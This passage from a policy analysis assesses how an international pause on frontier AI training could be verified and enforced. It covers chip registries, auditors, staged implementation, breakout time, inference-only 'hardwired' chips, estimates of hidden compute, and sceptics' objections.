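A cheat could also split the work across many small clusters. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 63 of these, linked over the internet, would have as many chips as a single cluster of 1,000. This would be slower than using a single cluster and would involve more people, any of whom might reveal the operation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this threat.

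| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside companies | How a known company uses its chips | Usable now, on a small scale | Few trusted auditors |
| Inspectors from a rival country | The same, across borders | Usable once both governments agree | Exposes secrets |
| Tax, sales and factory records | Where large numbers of chips went | Usable now | Misses smuggled and many older chips |
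| Technical proof that chips only run finished models | That declared chips aren't training | No known prototype at the standard needed | Hidden data in outputs |
| Inference-only chips | The same, without constant checks | One to four years, estimated in 2025 | Some current designs can still train |

### One to five years: building the machinery

Several constraints could loosen in this period if work on them starts soon. A programme that doubled the number of auditors every nine months would have about ten times as many after two and a half years. Companies could agree on common safety standards, as the second step of Amodei's plan requires, and a standards body could turn them into tests that different auditors apply in the same way. Standards that only the companies write will probably suit the companies, so a regulator should be able to reject them.

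A chip registry is technically fairly easy to start. AI chips are expensive, and Fithian points out in Nautilus that businesses declare them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes combining such tracking with licences and FLOP limits built into the hardware, and calls the result a pause button. It concludes that the design is feasible but collective will is missing. This conclusion is too optimistic about the hardware limits but fair about the registry, which could start without them or the licences.

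Talks with China can proceed alongside this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests an even smaller first step, bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. It also argues that governments may find it easier to channel AI development than to restrict what AI can do. Small steps like these don't limit compute or deployment, but they let officials find out whether the other side can keep a modest promise.

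Preparation matters more for an international cap than for a national one. If the two governments decided to pause tomorrow, AI Futures Project thinks each might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips, because nobody could prove what the chips were doing. Customers would then lose most of their AI services. If verification tools were ready, the same chips could keep serving customers. Spending on verification beforehand therefore makes a pause much less disruptive, and governments that know this are more likely to agree to one.

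The MIRI draft can come into force in stages, and each part should come after the parts it depends on. Countries would first count their chips and report new ones, which is useful even if the later stages never happen. They would then move large clusters into monitored sites, and after that limit training runs. Restrictions on research would come last, because they are the most intrusive and the hardest to check. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, so countries couldn't stop at limiting training runs.

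A drawback of staging is that it gives companies notice. A developer that expects a training limit in two years can rush its largest run or buy chips before the registry opens. Governments can reduce this risk by backdating the registry and freezing the size of training runs as soon as talks begin.

The level at which governments set the cap affects how hard it is to enforce. *AI breakout time* borrows a measure from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. A higher cap shortens that time because the violator has less progress left to make and stronger models to speed up the research. If governments wait to impose the cap until models are close to dangerous, they will need inspectors who can find a breach within weeks.

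### Beyond five years: chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a plan for a "hardwired pause". Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday claim in their article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

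The plan relies on the small number of firms that can make AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* likewise argues that governments could stop the production of AI chips by watching a few suppliers, while letting factories keep making phone chips.

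This is a good way to avoid the dry-tinder problem, since the compute that builds up during the pause can't train anything. AI services also keep getting cheaper for customers. But the plan depends on several assumptions, and some are much more likely to hold than others.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chips that can run AI models but not train them as moderately feasible within one to four years. It warns that people could probably adapt some of today's inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. Chips with one model's weights fixed in the circuits are a better choice for preventing training. TrendForce (2026) reports that companies such as Taalas already store weights in permanent memory, which saves a lot of power.

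Chips with a model's weights fixed in metal have been unattractive because better models soon make them obsolete. A pause would remove that drawback. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a design that would also make them cheaper to produce. It cuts the cost of photomasks, the stencils used to print a chip, by 86.5% for the first version and by 92.3% for a later version with new weights. These results are for a design, not a chip in mass production. Cheap revisions also matter for safety because the fixed weights cannot be patched. If users found a dangerous flaw in the model, the remedy would be a filter around it or a new chip.

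**Governments can control the old chips while new ones replace them.** Replacement will take years, and until it is complete the hardwired pause needs the same audits and inspections as any other cap. Fithian acknowledges that the verification tools are still in development. The hardwired pause can therefore extend a working agreement but can't start one.

**Few chips would stay hidden.** Suppose the world has chips equivalent to 20 million H100s (an invented figure) and a census misses 1.5% of them, or 300,000. If an Astra chip does the work of about two and a half H100s, training Astra took roughly as much compute as 100,000 H100s provide in a year, so the hidden chips could repeat the training in four months. But they would have to be in one network, and at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw over 400 megawatts, which intelligence agencies would probably notice.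 A hidden cluster of 10,000 would draw only 14 megawatts, like an ordinary data centre, and its chips would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford.

**Training costs don't fall too fast.** This is the weakest assumption. Let D be the training compute at which a model becomes dangerous, as a multiple of Astra's, and let g be the yearly gain from better methods. A cheat who trains for a year needs 100,000 × D H100s at the start of the pause. That falls to the breakdown point of 10,000 after

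log(10 × D) / log(g) years.

| Dangerous model, compared with Astra | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same compute | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 times | 17.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

If methods improve threefold a year, which seems a prudent assumption for planning, the pause would last ten years only if the danger began at nearly 6,000 times Astra's compute. If the danger began at ten times Astra's compute, a ten-year pause would require methods to improve by no more than about 1.6-fold a year. Progress might well slow that much once nobody could test ideas at scale, but the pause would probably also need limits on research. If inspectors could find clusters of 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, that would add only about two years at the threefold rate.

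Old chips also wear out, but more slowly. If a tenth of the remaining hidden chips failed each year, about a third would still work after ten years.

**A hardwired pause depends on finished models staying safe to use.** *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that repeated attempts and longer reasoning can bring a smaller model to frontier-level results. A hardwired pause would produce enormous numbers of the cheap inference chips these techniques need, so an approved model's abilities would keep rising. If Astra proved dangerous when given ten times the computing time for each task, governments would have to restrict inference too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists that capacity separately from restricting training.

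A pause of three to six years therefore looks plausible if both governments want it and inspectors find most of the chips. A decade is possible, but would require slower progress in methods or a danger far beyond current models.

Writing in Mint, the plan's proponents concede that policymakers in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience for it, and that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists. Those companies would have a strong reason to prolong the pause after it had served its purpose. The plan would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. These would let alignment research continue, but a cheat might also use any of them for undeclared work.

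### What the sceptics doubt

David Manheim, who wants a regulator for frontier models, has also criticised calls for a pause that lack criteria and a means of enforcement. He is right, since nobody can assess whether a rule is feasible without knowing what it forbids. His criticism applies less to the detailed plans of 2025 and 2026, which specify training limits, cluster sizes and inspection rights. Their remaining gaps are mostly in the conditions for ending the cap.

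Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, calls a global pause structurally unlikely in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. If the obstacle is the structure of competition, better inspectors won't remove it, because each country and company still gains by going faster. Verification can influence a country that would stop if others did, but not one that wants to win. Holliday and his colleagues studied only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause and need proof of each other's restraint.

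Others doubt the companies' motives or the danger. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage and shape regulation, and so keep out competitors. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) points out that three years after the first pause letter, humans are still around and US unemployment is only 4.3%. These objections make a cap harder to pass, though they don't show that it would fail technically. Legislators have to convince voters who have heard such warnings before and can see that the companies giving them may profit.

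In the table below, "evidence" means a record, measurement or existing product supports the entry, and "judgement" means the entry rests on someone's estimate or on the reasoning above.

| Constraint | Within a year | One to five years | Beyond five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking known companies | METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic (evidence); there are too few auditors for every developer (judgement) | Enough auditors, if training starts soon (judgement) | Inference-only chips replace some audits (judgement) |
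| Finding hidden chips | Records reveal large purchases (evidence); clusters below about 10,000 H100s may escape (judgement) | A registry covers most chips but misses many old ones (judgement) | Small hidden clusters become dangerous as methods improve (evidence that they improve, judgement on the rate) |
| Law | A national pause may be possible now, but some rules need Congress (judgement) | A bill with an emergency shutdown power exists (evidence); whether it passes or anyone uses it is uncertain (judgement) | A treaty has to survive changes of government (judgement) |
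| Politics | The US president opposed a slowdown in September 2026 (evidence); an incident could change that (judgement) | A US–China dialogue exists (evidence); an agreement to cap AI may follow (judgement) | Both governments stay patient for years (judgement) |
| Cost | Chip shares fell 3–6% in a day on talk of a pause (evidence); sales of current models continue (judgement) | Verification tools make a joint pause much cheaper (judgement) | Hardwired chips exist (evidence); they can replace the old stock at a bearable price (judgement) |
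| China catching up | About a year after a US halt (judgement, based on a measured lead) | A US cap alone no longer works (judgement) | The cap depends on China taking part (judgement) |
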